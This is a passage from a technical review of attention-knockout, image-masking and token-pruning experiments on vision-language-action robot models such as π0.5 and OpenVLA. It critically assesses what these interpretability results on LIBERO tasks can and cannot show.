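A generation cut stops the action tokens from attending to a modality's positions, which blocks the direct route. A prefill cut blocks the mediated routes by stopping image and text positions from attending to each other before the model generates any action. In π0.5, Shi and colleagues applied the prefill cut in both directions. OpenVLA's image positions already can't attend to the text, so the cut only stops the text positions from attending to the image.

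Blocking a single layer may have little effect, because the residual stream carries information past that layer and the action tokens can attend to the same positions in the next one. Shi and colleagues therefore also blocked windows of three, five or seven neighbouring layers, and all layers at once. If the robot fails when all layers are blocked but succeeds when any single window is blocked, the information probably passes through many layers. If blocking one narrow window makes the robot fail, they treat those layers as a possible bottleneck.

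### Cuts in π0.5 and OpenVLA

The table gives success rates with the cuts applied in every layer. Each figure comes from 200 episodes.

| Model and cut | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **π0.5**, no cut | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| prefill: image and text can't read each other | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| generation: no text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
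| generation: no instruction words | 86.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| generation: no start marker or newline | 57.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| generation: no image | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| generation: only start marker and newline | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| prefill cut and no text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
| prefill cut and no image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **OpenVLA**, no cut | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
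| prefill: text can't read the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| generation: no text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| generation: no prompt except the newline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| generation: no newline | 53.5% | 75.5% | 80.0% | 71.5% |
| generation: no image | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
| prefill cut and no text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| prefill cut and no image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

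LIBERO-Goal is the most informative suite for π0.5 because its ten tasks share one scene, so a robot that always carried out the same task would succeed about 10 per cent of the time. π0.5 succeeded in 96.5 per cent of episodes when its action tokens couldn't attend to any text, but in only 11.5 per cent after the prefill cut. The instruction must have reached the action tokens through the image positions.

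This helps explain why a random sentence hurt performance so much on LIBERO-Goal in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, even though the instruction's norm-weighted share was modest. That share covers only the direct route, which is nearly dispensable here.

Shi and colleagues conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on the path from vision to action, which limits the role of language. The dependence on vision is well supported, since blocking attention to the image reduced success to nearly zero on every suite. But π0.5's image positions also contain information from the instruction. Blocking them removes both the image and most of the instruction, so this test can't show that language matters little.

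On LIBERO-10, the prefill cut and the text cut did less harm together than either did alone. Success fell to zero with the prefill cut and to 39.0 per cent with the text cut, but it was 71.5 per cent with both. Each figure comes from 200 episodes, so chance can't explain gaps this large. A likely explanation is that the prefill cut stops the text tokens from attending to the image, which produces text vectors unlike any the action tokens attended to in training. Attending to these vectors would throw the arm off course, and the text cut would prevent that by blocking them.

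If so, the zero doesn't measure how much π0.5 depends on the exchange between image and text. The combined cut stops the instruction from reaching the action, yet π0.5 still completed most of the LIBERO-10 and LIBERO-Spatial episodes. On LIBERO-Goal its success rate fell to 10.5 per cent, as one would expect without the instruction.

The 39.0 per cent on LIBERO-10 is also weaker evidence about the instruction than it seems. Blocking only the instruction words lowered the success rate by 7.5 points, while blocking only the start marker and the newline lowered it by 36.0. Since π0.5's start marker supplies a nearly constant vector, part of this loss may come from removing a constant that the network depends on. The effect of blocking the newline is harder to interpret, because the newline can attend to both the image and the instruction during the prefill and may hold a summary of them. The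 prompt in this set-up doesn't contain the robot's joint angles, so they did not contribute to this result.

No test on OpenVLA blocks attention to the instruction words alone. The blocked "text" also includes a fixed question around the instruction, and the positions at the end of the prompt can collect information from both the image and the instruction. OpenVLA fails completely when text is blocked, which shows that the action tokens need something from the text positions, but that information could be mostly visual. OpenVLA still scores 44.0 per cent on LIBERO-Spatial when the action tokens have no direct access to the image. This supports the same reading, because the text positions had already attended to the image during the prefill.

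OpenVLA's design adds a further complication. The model predicts the first of its seven numbers at the last position of the prompt, but Shi and colleagues list only the action tokens as action positions. If that last position counts as part of the prefill, the prefill cut makes the model choose a change in the gripper's position without any visual information, which could by itself make every episode fail. The generation cut would then still let the first number draw directly on the image.

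In the window experiments on LIBERO-10, π0.5 had one especially vulnerable region, where blocking attention to the image reduced success to 4 per cent. Blocking attention to the text in any one window had little effect. In OpenVLA, blocking the text or making the prefill cut in any one of several windows was enough to reduce success to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA distributes critical information more broadly. By their rule, though, each of those windows is a candidate bottleneck, so OpenVLA may have several. The comparison is also uneven, since a seven-layer window covers 39 per cent of π0.5's 18 layers but only 22 per cent of OpenVLA's 32.

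### High attention to language that π0.5 hardly needs

In *VLA Knows Its Limits*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed that π0.5's action tokens give unusually high attention to the first language token, in every layer and at every refinement step. This token is probably the start marker that Zheng and colleagues identified as an attention sink. Wang and colleagues then masked all language tokens and renormalised the other weights. In a milder version, they moved half of the attention on language to the other tokens.

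The tests used two versions of π0.5, one that plans 10 actions at a time and one that plans 50. Both carried out 10 actions before planning again.

| Planned actions and attention | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, unchanged | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.2% | 90.4% |
| 10, language masked | 97.7% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 91.3% |
| 10, half of language attention moved | 98.5% | 99.2% | 96.9% | 90.7% |
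| 50, unchanged | 94.9% | 97.1% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| 50, language masked | 92.8% | 93.7% | 81.7% | 79.6% |
| 50, half of language attention moved | 94.8% | 96.7% | 89.6% | 92.1% |

The unchanged results for 50 actions seem to be one column out of place in the paper's table, so the table here follows the order in the paper's main results.

With ten planned actions, masking never lowered the score by more than 1.4 points, even on LIBERO-Goal. High attention to the language tokens therefore did not show that π0.5 needed to read them directly. With 50 planned actions, masking lowered the score by 11.0 points on LIBERO-Goal and 11.6 on LIBERO-10, which is more than the marginal loss that Wang and colleagues describe. They also report that moving half of the attention sometimes improved on the original model. With the columns realigned, the only gain for 50 actions is 0.9 points on LIBERO-10, which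 is within the variation between runs.

Wang and colleagues argue that the vision tokens absorbed most of the linguistic information during training, so attention to the words is largely redundant. But training alone can't put a new episode's instruction into the image positions. The instruction has to reach them through attention during the prefill, and the LIBERO-Goal results of Shi and colleagues suggest that it does. Wang and colleagues didn't block this indirect route from the instruction through the image positions to the actions, so on the suites where the scene alone reveals the task, their results would look much the same if π0.5 had ignored the instruction.

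On LIBERO-10, removing access to the text lowered the score by 54.5 points in one study and by 0 to 11.6 points in the other. The loss evidently depends on the trained version of π0.5 and on how it plans, so a single knockout result shouldn't count as a fixed property of the model.

### Two routes with opposite effects

In familiar scenes, it's hard to see what each route contributes, because a robot makes the same movement whether it finds the butter in the picture or remembers where the butter usually is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two using five LIBERO-Object tasks from LIBERO-PRO in which the requested object has swapped places with another one. They recorded where the gripper first closed, and counted it as a reach if it closed on the requested object.

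π0.5 usually went to the object's old place, although its attention suggested that it had located the object. Averaged over nine moved objects, attention from the object's name to the patches that showed it was 6.4 times the average for the image. In four other VLA models, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues then blocked one route at a time in all layers. They closed the mediated route by blocking attention from the image positions to the instruction, and the direct route by blocking attention from the action tokens to the instruction. The table gives the number of episodes out of 200.

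| Model and cut | Reached the moved object | Closed at its old place | Closed anywhere else | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no cut | 29 | 119 | 52 | 15 |
| π0.5, mediated route cut | 0 | 112 | 88 | 5 |
| π0.5, direct route cut | 64 | 61 | 75 | 81 |
| π0.5, both cut | 4 | 86 | 110 | 8 |
| π0, no cut | 0 | 197 | 3 | 0 |
| π0, mediated route cut | 0 | 126 | 74 | 22 |
| π0, direct route cut | 0 | 198 | 2 | 0 |
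| π0, both cut | 2 | 128 | 70 | 19 |

In two of the five tasks, the swap puts the object where other tasks' targets stood during training. If the robot closes its gripper there, it may be repeating another memorised movement, so Zhang and colleagues don't count this as a reach, even if the robot goes on to complete the task. If these cases are counted, π0.5 reached the object 43 times with no cut and 104 times with the direct route cut.

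The instruction therefore helps the arm find the butter's current location when it acts through the image positions (the mediated route), but draws the arm to the butter's old location when it acts through the direct route. The extra reaches depend on the mediated route, since only 4 remain when both routes are cut.

Damage from the cut is unlikely to explain the increase. A damaged policy may well stop finding an object, but it probably wouldn't double its reaches and complete five times as many tasks. Damage could more easily explain the loss of all 29 reaches, but Zhang and colleagues also made this cut in the original scenes, where the gripper still closed on the right object in 213 of 250 episodes. Repeating the experiment with 250 episodes per cut in the rearranged scenes gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches falling to 0 with one cut and rising to 71 with the other.

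When Zhang and colleagues cut the direct route, reaches more than doubled, but the action tokens' attention to the object's patches was still 1.04 times its normal value in the median episode, so it would not have predicted the improvement. Cutting the mediated route lowered this attention to 0.54 of its normal value. The attention therefore has some relation to behaviour, but it tracks only the mediated route's influence.

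In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route cut. This agrees with Shi and colleagues, who found that cutting attention to text did almost no harm, but a cut can be nearly harmless even when the model uses the route. π0.5 does use the direct route, and losing it has little effect in a familiar scene because both routes direct the model to the same object.

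Zhang and colleagues also tested what the direct route carries by giving the action tokens a different instruction from the one the image positions read. In a task with alphabet soup, the gripper closed at the soup's old place in 29 of 50 episodes when the action tokens read the soup instruction. When they read an instruction for another object, or nothing, that number fell to 9, and reaches rose from 21 to 41. In a task with orange juice, 16 of 50 closes were at another object's old place when the action tokens read that object's instruction, and none were there when they read the juice instruction. These results cover only two tasks, but they are more convincing than a plain knockout because the action tokens still read a real instruction.

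The direct influence comes from more than the object's name. Blocking the action tokens' attention to the name alone left 30 reaches, practically the same as with no blocking. The positions of other words can hold information about the name after the prefill, so adding up the attention on the noun would miss much of the direct influence. On the mediated route, however, blocking the image positions' attention to the name alone removed every reach.

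The two routes contribute differently in π0. Cutting the direct route changed nothing, while cutting the mediated route reduced closes at the old place from 197 to 126. Part of π0's memorised behaviour therefore seems to depend on what the image positions read from the instruction. A mediated route can transmit a shortcut as well as information about where the object is.

### Which layers introduce a shortcut

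Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, used knockouts to locate a different shortcut. They trained models on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. A model that had learned to recognise the task by the angle would then carry out the wrong one. When the angles differed most, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99 per cent of episodes and π0.5 in all of them. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never attempted the wrong task, but it completed the right one in only 10 per cent of episodes.

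Running whole episodes for every layer and modality would take a long time, so Gerigk and colleagues devised a measure that needs only the first image. They average the action tokens' vectors in the last layer, which gives a vector $h$, and compare it with two reference vectors from training. One, $c_{\text{task}}$, comes from the same instruction, and the other, $c_{\text{cue}}$, from the same camera angle. The action margin is

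$$
m=\frac{\|h-c_{\text{task}}\|-\|h-c_{\text{cue}}\|}{\|c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\|}.
$$

A positive margin means $h$ is closer to the vector for the camera angle, so the model will probably follow the shortcut. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the margin correlated strongly with how often the robot attempted the wrong task (Kendall's τ of 0.83).

They then blocked the action tokens' attention to the images, the instruction, the robot's state or the other action tokens, one layer at a time, and recorded how much the margin fell. In all three models they plotted, attention to the images pushed the action tokens towards the shortcut in early layers. In later layers, attention to the instruction and to other action tokens could undo this. The correction was strongest in SmolVLA, and in models prone to the shortcut it was weak or went in the wrong direction. Two models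 could therefore give the instruction the same total attention and behave differently, because only one uses it to correct the early visual signal.

However, a change in the margin can reflect general damage rather than a specific effect. Suppose the two reference vectors are one unit apart and $h$ lies on the line between them, 0.1 from the camera vector and 0.9 from the task vector. The margin is 0.8. If a knockout pushes $h$ one unit perpendicular to that line, toward neither reference, the distances become about 1.00 and 1.35 and the margin drops to 0.34. This drop would make it look as if the blocked modality promotes the shortcut. In a model with a negative margin, the same push would make it look as if the modality corrects the shortcut. Results with the opposite sign, such as a correction in a model that mostly follows the camera angle, are more convincing because such a push can't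 produce them.

### Knockouts in models that produce text

Some experiments on vision-language models support a closer link between attention and the input a model relies on. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) asked four models to name the fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. Attention to the image peaked when the models named the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked when they produced the number.

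Blocking attention to the image at the fruit's name cut accuracy sharply, from 64.9 to 15.0 per cent in one seven-billion-parameter model. Blocking it during the preceding words, "the fruit in the image is", did not reduce accuracy. Attention to the instruction rose when the models moved on to the puzzle, and blocking it at that point reduced the share of puzzles the same model answered from 83.9 to 0.2 per cent.

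But these peaks are rises above each group's average attention, which Gupta and colleagues subtracted before comparing moments because some tokens always receive a lot. In one example, the first token of the sequence took about 30 per cent of the attention, yet blocking it throughout didn't lower accuracy. A similar test for a VLA model would block the instruction only when attention to it rises, for instance when a robot with a spoon has to choose an ingredient.

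Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that mediated routes matter more for some tasks. They ran a model on two pictures with the same question and copied the vectors at the text positions from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the picture the vectors came from, the model is getting its visual information from the text positions.

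For questions about the spatial relation between two objects, the model's answer followed the text positions in 98 per cent of cases with drawn shapes and 91 per cent with photographs. When naming an object, the model followed the image positions almost every time. When locating an object in the picture, it used the image positions with drawn shapes and mostly the text positions with photographs. Giving the model a list of possible answers was enough to make it draw on the text positions when naming objects.

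When Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct route from the image, models switched to the text positions and still answered correctly. A knockout can therefore show what a model is able to do without a route rather than what it normally does. If blocking a route does no harm, the model may still normally use it, as π0.5 does with its direct route. The LIBERO-Goal results still support the conclusion that the mediated route can carry the instruction, because the robot succeeded with no other route open.

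### Shifting attention towards the instruction

One obvious way to fix a robot that ignores its instruction is to increase its attention to the words. Gupta and colleagues found some support for this approach in text generation. They used a task in which a picture and its caption disagree about how objects are arranged. When the model was about to describe one source's version, they multiplied its attention to that source. One model then described both versions correctly in 49.8 per cent of cases, up from 21.3. Boosting attention to the image throughout lowered the figure to 8.6 per cent, so the benefit depended on knowing which source the model needed at each moment.

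Zhang and colleagues mention IGAR, a method that shifts a VLA model's attention towards the instruction without retraining it. Their own results suggest this is risky in π0.5, where more attention from the action tokens to the instruction could strengthen the direct route that pulls the arm towards an object's previous position.

This problem occurred with CAG, a method that runs the model with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. When the objects were moved, CAG reduced the number of reaches for the alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. The gripper usually went to the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

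Zhang and colleagues instead treat the two routes separately. Let $v$ be the direction in which π0.5 would refine its planned actions, $v_{-\text{med}}$ the direction when the main camera's image positions can't read the object names, and $v_{-\text{dir}}$ the direction when the action tokens can't read the instruction. Their method replaces $v$ with

$$
\tilde v=v+5\,(v-v_{-\text{med}})-(v-v_{-\text{dir}}),
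$$

which amplifies the influence of the mediated route and removes that of the direct one. On all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, reaches rose from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent and success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. On the original LIBERO tasks, success fell only slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. The method added no reaches for the barbecue sauce, an object whose name didn't draw attention to the right patches. Attention between words and image positions was useful here for predicting where the mediated route could help.

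Changing attention during training isn't a reliable remedy either. Gerigk and colleagues added a penalty on the action tokens' attention to the image. In every model they tested, changing the instruction then moved the action tokens' vectors far more than changing the camera angle did. SmolVLA, which hadn't followed the camera angle even without the penalty, completed the right task in 67 per cent of the swapped episodes, up from 10 per cent. But π0 still attempted the wrong task in 68 per cent of them, and π0.5 in 79 per cent.

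The result resembles that of Pruthi and colleagues, whose classifiers kept using gender words after a penalty removed nearly all attention to them. In π0.5, the camera angle may still get through by way of the text positions, which attend to the images during the prefill. Gerigk and colleagues had more success with a training method that keeps changing how the image vectors encode the task, which makes the camera angle a less dependable signal. It reduced π0's wrong attempts from 99 per cent to none, but failed in one of three training runs with π0.5.

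### What a drop in success can measure

A knockout puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, and the resulting failure may have little to do with missing information. One sign of this is π0.5's result on LIBERO-10, where two cuts did less harm than one. Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in the smallest model they tested. Blocking the image only for the token being generated reduced fruit accuracy from 65.1 to 6.4 per cent, but accuracy was 31.1 per cent when they also stopped the tokens in between from passing on image information. Since removing more information can do less damage, the size of a drop can't be used to measure how much information a route carries.

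Shi and colleagues answer part of this concern by pointing to cases where blocking attention did almost no harm. On average, blocking the instruction words lowered π0.5's score by 1.3 points and blocking the newline lowered OpenVLA's by 0.4, so the procedure doesn't break the models by itself. But blocking these tokens may also remove far less attention than blocking hundreds of image patches, and so rescale the other weights far less. A fairer control would block an equally large share of attention on positions that carry no information about the current scene.

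Success rates are also hard to interpret because each movement starts from where the last one left the robot. Small errors can add up over a few hundred steps, taking the arm somewhere unfamiliar and causing the episode to fail just as it would if the model could no longer see the object at all. Comparing the first planned movement with and without attention blocked, from the same starting noise, would separate these cases. Recording where the gripper first closes also helps distinguish an arm that goes to the wrong object from one that fails to grasp the right one.

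Researchers can avoid the rescaling by leaving every position readable and replacing a position's contents with those from another episode, as Zheng and colleagues did with π0.5's start marker.

Substituting vectors from another run can also show that a route is sufficient to change the action. A knockout shows at most that the model needs the route under the test conditions, and Shi and colleagues leave sufficiency to future work. In an experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, Swann and colleagues (2026) replaced the vectors at π0.5's image positions with those from a run with a different instruction. This could redirect the arm to the other instruction's target, even though the action tokens could still read the original words. Swann and colleagues also found information about the target's location in later text positions, so the image positions aren't the only place where π0.5 combines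 the image with the instruction.

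## Attention to regions of the image

Attention might show which parts of the image matter even if attention shares don't reveal which modality a model relies on. Researchers can test this fairly directly by covering an object, such as butter, in the camera image and checking whether the robot still picks it up.

### Attention on the robot and the objects

Shi and colleagues recorded how much attention the action tokens of π0.5 and OpenVLA gave to each image patch on LIBERO-10. The simulator knows which patches show the robot and the task's objects, and these patches form a mask $M$. With $A_j$ for the attention on patch $j$, averaged over action tokens, and $H$ for the tenth of the patches with the most attention, they computed

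$$
\text{Mass}=\frac{\sum_{j\in M}A_j}{\sum_j A_j},\qquad \text{IoU}_{90}=\frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|},\qquad \text{Hit}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the most attended patch is in } M\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

Mass is the fraction of the image attention that falls on the mask, and IoU₉₀ is the overlap between the mask and the most attended patches. These are the averages over whole episodes:

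| Measure | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| mass on robot and objects | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| hit rate on robot and objects | 96.0% | 63.5% |
| overlap with robot and objects | 0.197 | 0.223 |
| overlap with objects alone | 0.150 | 0.138 |

OpenVLA's most attended patch almost always shows the robot or an object. π0.5's does so much less often, although slightly more of its total attention falls on the same regions. This hit rate depends on a single patch, so a model with one strong peak on the arm scores well wherever the rest of its attention goes. It also doesn't distinguish a peak on the arm from one on an object.

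All three measures depend on how much of the picture the mask covers, which isn't in the results table. If the robot and objects fill 30 per cent of the picture, randomly placed attention would have a mass and a hit rate of 30 per cent and an overlap of about 0.08. Perfectly placed attention would have an overlap of only 0.33.

Shi and colleagues also compared attention in the two halves of each episode. When the task was to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot. They take this as a sign that attention follows the order of the subtasks. But the gripper also moves from the stove to the pot, so attention that only followed the gripper would look similar.

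The figures for each half of the episode also don't quite fit those for the whole episode. OpenVLA's hit rate is 92.0 per cent in the first half and 94.3 in the second, but 96.0 for the whole episode. The average for the whole can't be higher than the averages for both halves, so the masks or the samples must have differed.

### Hiding the target or the robot

To find out which regions the models need, Shi and colleagues covered parts of the camera images while the robot worked. Filling a region with the background colour makes its contents disappear, filling it with black leaves a silhouette, and a mosaic preserves rough shapes. The table shows how many percentage points each change lowered the success rate, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. With unaltered images, the average success rates were 86.6 per cent for π0.5, 69.5 for OpenVLA and 96.2 for OpenVLA-OFT.

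| Hidden region and replacement | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| target object, background colour | 76.5 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| target object, black | 45.9 | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| target object, mosaic | 29.2 | 13.9 | 18.5 |
| gripper, background colour | 52.9 | 52.3 | 3.1 |
| gripper, black | 6.7 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| whole robot, background colour | 56.3 | 69.4 | 18.4 |
| whole robot, black | 14.5 | 66.0 | 8.8 |
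| robot except gripper, background colour | 7.0 | 46.5 | 5.0 |
| everything else, black | 25.3 | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| everything else, mosaic | 7.8 | 2.8 | 4.9 |

π0.5 suffers most when the target disappears, while OpenVLA fails almost completely when the robot does. OpenVLA doesn't receive the arm's joint angles, so the picture is its only source for the arm's position. OpenVLA-OFT can receive them as a separate input, which may be why it copes much better.

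The attention measures don't predict this difference between π0.5 and OpenVLA. The two models' attention overlaps with the objects about equally, and the other measures count the robot and the objects together. The comparison is also limited because Shi and colleagues measured attention only on LIBERO-10, where the target and the robot are both essential to both models. When the target was painted over, π0.5 completed none of these tasks and OpenVLA completed 5.0 per cent. When the robot was painted over, π0.5 completed 3.4 per cent and OpenVLA completed none. The robot and objects therefore matter to both models, but attention to them doesn't show which matters more.

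Attention weights are less reliable for showing which regions don't matter. About 41 per cent of OpenVLA's image attention and 37 per cent of π0.5's falls outside the robot and the objects. Turning that whole area into a mosaic lowered OpenVLA's success on LIBERO-10 only from 54.3 to 48.0 per cent, and π0.5's from 75.0 to 57.8. The models evidently need little detail there, despite how much they attend to it.

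What replaces a masked region can matter as much as which region is masked. Painting over the gripper in the background colour lowered π0.5's score by 52.9 points, but replacing it with a black silhouette lowered the score by only 6.7, presumably because the silhouette still shows where the gripper is.

A model may not need to see its target to complete a task. X-VLA, another model in the study, completed 98.6 per cent of LIBERO-Object episodes normally and 94.2 per cent with the target painted over in the background colour. It may have memorised where each object usually is or inferred its position from the rest of the scene.

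### Pruning by attention

Many methods make a model faster by removing image tokens and keeping those that receive the most attention. Removing tokens this way also tests whether attention is a good guide to importance, since a model should keep working if it loses only unimportant tokens.

The drawer task in Liu and colleagues' experiments is a counterexample, because CogACT did better there without its most attended tokens than with the full image. However, the 45 tokens they kept were the lowest-ranked of a preselected group with high attention, not the least attended in the whole image. On the task of moving one object near another, neither selection matched the 83.8 per cent that CogACT reached with all 256 tokens.

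Liu and colleagues then looked for a way to tell when to trust attention. The entropy of the attention didn't separate the two cases, but the stability of the top tokens' ranking between successive layers, measured with Kendall's τ, separated them with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rankings were more stable where the top tokens were harmful. They suggest this is because the model settles on an irrelevant feature early and never corrects the mistake.

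That figure may overstate what stability reveals about attention. Liu and colleagues describe it as a relationship with "task types". If they labelled every frame of the drawer task as harmful and every frame of the other task as helpful, any property that differs between drawers and loose objects would predict the labels well.

Liu and colleagues' pruning method, TIES, keeps fewer of the most attended tokens when the rankings are stable and fills the remaining places with a uniform sample. With 56 tokens, it raised CogACT's average success on four simulated tasks from 72.7 to 78.1 per cent. But OpenVLA's success fell from 34.3 to 28.3 per cent on the same benchmark, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 96.9 to 94.3 per cent on LIBERO. Liu and colleagues call the link between stability and importance a heuristic.

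*FastVLA* (Xu, Qian et al., 2026) compared three ways of ranking image patches: by attention from the words of the prompt, from all tokens, or from the other patches. The table averages the results for CogACT over two tasks, each in two versions of the simulator.

| Ranking by attention from | 30% of patches removed | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the prompt | 86.6% | 81.9% | 63.9% | 38.2% |
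| all tokens | 86.3% | 79.5% | 62.1% | 39.4% |
| other image patches | 84.0% | 73.5% | 50.9% | 8.1% |

The choice of ranking hardly mattered when few patches were removed, but when 90 per cent were removed, the two rankings that included the words did far better than the one based on the image alone. On LIBERO, with OpenVLA-OFT, ranking patches by attention from the prompt also clearly worked better than ranking them by attention from all tokens.

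However, these scores aren't the model's attention weights. Xu and colleagues compute them from the vectors that enter the language model, without using its learned query and key matrices. The scores measure how similar a word's vector is to a patch's vector. They can't include OpenVLA-OFT's action tokens, which are still empty when they enter the model. The experiment supports using the instruction to choose patches, but it doesn't test whether the patches that action tokens attend to are the important ones.

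### Attention in failed episodes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DTP*, studied the action tokens' own attention in the VLA models SpatialVLA, Nora and UniVLA. They first marked an "important region", the image patches that receive the most attention from the prompt in a few selected layers. For UniVLA, whose prompt comes before the image and so can't attend to it, they used the similarity between word and patch vectors instead. They also gave the corners of the image less weight and smoothed the result.

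They then added up the action tokens' attention to all other patches. For all three models, this sum was higher in failed episodes than in successful ones (p < 0.001). The difference was clearest in the middle of an episode, when the robot grasps and moves the object.

Scattered attention may have caused the failures, but the failures could also have caused the scattered attention. After a robot knocks over the spoon or misses its grasp, the scene is unfamiliar, and the model's attention may spread as a result. Difficult tasks could also produce both more failures and more scattered attention. Comparing successful and failed episodes of the same task, using only the steps before anything had visibly gone wrong, could reduce these problems.

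The important region also comes from the model's own attention, not from a record of where the objects are. The "unimportant" patches are those that the prompt attended to less. If the action tokens attend to the spoon but the prompt does not, this measure counts the spoon as a distraction.

Li and colleagues went further by intervening. Their method removes a patch outside the important region if its attention exceeds a set multiple of the highest attention inside the region, and the model then predicts the action again. These are the average success rates on four tasks with a simulated WidowX arm:

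| Patches removed | SpatialVLA | Nora | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.2% | 6.2% | 68.7% |
| distracting patches | 37.5% | 11.5% | 74.0% |
| distracting patches, region not smoothed or corrected | 29.2% | 4.2% | 67.7% |
| random patches outside the important region | 17.7% | 5.2% | 62.5% |
| random patches anywhere | 15.6% | 3.1% | 53.1% |

This is better evidence than the correlation because Li and colleagues remove the patches at the start, so the removal can affect the outcome but not the reverse. But the gains are small in absolute terms. The success rates for single tasks are multiples of 1/24, which implies 96 episodes per model. SpatialVLA completed 36 instead of 28, Nora 11 instead of 6, and UniVLA 71 instead of 66. Differences this small often arise by chance, although all three models improved and Nora also improved on every LIBERO suite, by 0.2 to 6.6 points.

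The controls cast doubt on the label "unimportant". Removing random patches from that region lowered SpatialVLA's success from 29.2 to 17.7 per cent, so the model either needed some of those patches or was disrupted by the gaps. The gains also disappeared without the smoothing and the corner correction. Part of the gains may therefore come from the assumption that objects are rarely in the corners, rather than from the attention.

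Successful pruning shows that the remaining patches are enough for the task. It doesn't show that the model relied on them before pruning, or that the removed patches had no effect. On LIBERO-Spatial, FastVLA kept about 104 of OpenVLA-OFT's 512 image tokens, and its success rate was 97.8 per cent, compared with 98.2 per cent with all 512. With so much redundancy, many different selections could work as long as each contains a few patches of the target. If removing heavily attended patches improves success, those patches did influence the robot, but harmfully, so high attention would be a sign of influence but not of usefulness.

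### Early and late layers

In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked at which depth a model needs the relevant image patches. They used an object detector to find the arm, the object and the area where the two meet in 1,500 recorded robot trajectories. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and their own model, QwenVLA-OFT.

They first mapped each patch's contribution with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to estimate how strongly each part of the image affects the predicted action. The contributions were concentrated on the arm and the object in early layers and spread over less relevant areas in deeper layers. They call these "attention maps" in the paper's introduction, but the maps don't show attention weights.

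Luo and colleagues then set the vectors of the relevant patches to zero at one layer and measured the error in the predicted action. Zeroing them in an early layer greatly increased the error, but in the deepest layers even zeroing all the relevant patches made little difference. They conclude that the deeper layers underuse visual information, which makes the actions less reliable.

A model that uses its vision well would show the same decline. Once the action tokens have taken in the butter's position, it stays in their residual streams, and erasing the butter's patches doesn't remove it. When the patches are erased later, fewer layers remain in which the action tokens could otherwise have read them. Erasing the same number of irrelevant patches at each depth would help show which effects are specific to the relevant ones.

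The result still matters for reading attention maps. If the action tokens pick up the object's position in early layers, a map from a late layer can miss the patches that determined the movement. The model may therefore have used the object's position even when a late-layer map shows attention spread over the background.

Luo and colleagues also used the action tokens' attention to choose patches. They gave the deeper layers of QwenVLA-OFT a second, more detailed set of image features from the vision model DINOv3 and kept only half of the patches. The table shows average success on four simulated tasks.

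| How the model chose the additional patches | Success rate |
|---|---|
| no additional features | 65.5% |
| DINOv3's summary of the whole image | 65.5% |
| attention from the instruction | 84.0% |
| attention from the action tokens, layers 4 to 19 | 88.0% |
| attention from the action tokens, layer 4 only | 85.0% |
| attention from the action tokens, layer 8 only | 69.0% |
| attention from the action tokens, layer 12 only | 82.5% |
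| attention from the action tokens, layer 16 only | 87.5% |

The action tokens' attention helps to find useful patches, since patches chosen without reference to the task gave no gain. Its four-point lead over attention from the instruction is less certain, because each rate comes from 200 episodes and the choice of layer alone changed the result by up to 18.5 points. Luo and colleagues trained the model to use these patches, so the experiment shows that attention can select good input for a new model, but not which input the old model relied on.

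### Scores from random masks

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, measured the effect of each patch on the action without using attention. Their Interventional Significance Score works as follows at each chosen step of an episode:

1. Predict an action $a^*$ from the unaltered images.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps each patch with probability $p$ and blurs the others.
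3. Predict an action $\hat a_k$ from the masked images and measure its squared distance from $a^*$.
4. Add this distance to the score of every patch that the mask blurred.
5. Repeat with $N$ masks and divide each score by $N(1-p)$.

For patch $j$, with $m_{kj}=1$ if mask $k$ keeps it and 0 if not, the score is

$$
S_j=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\|\hat a_k-a^*\|^2\,(1-m_{kj}).
$$

This is approximately the average change in the action over the masks that blur patch $j$. A patch with no influence still gets a nonzero score, because other patches blurred in the same masks change the action, so only the differences between patches' scores are meaningful.

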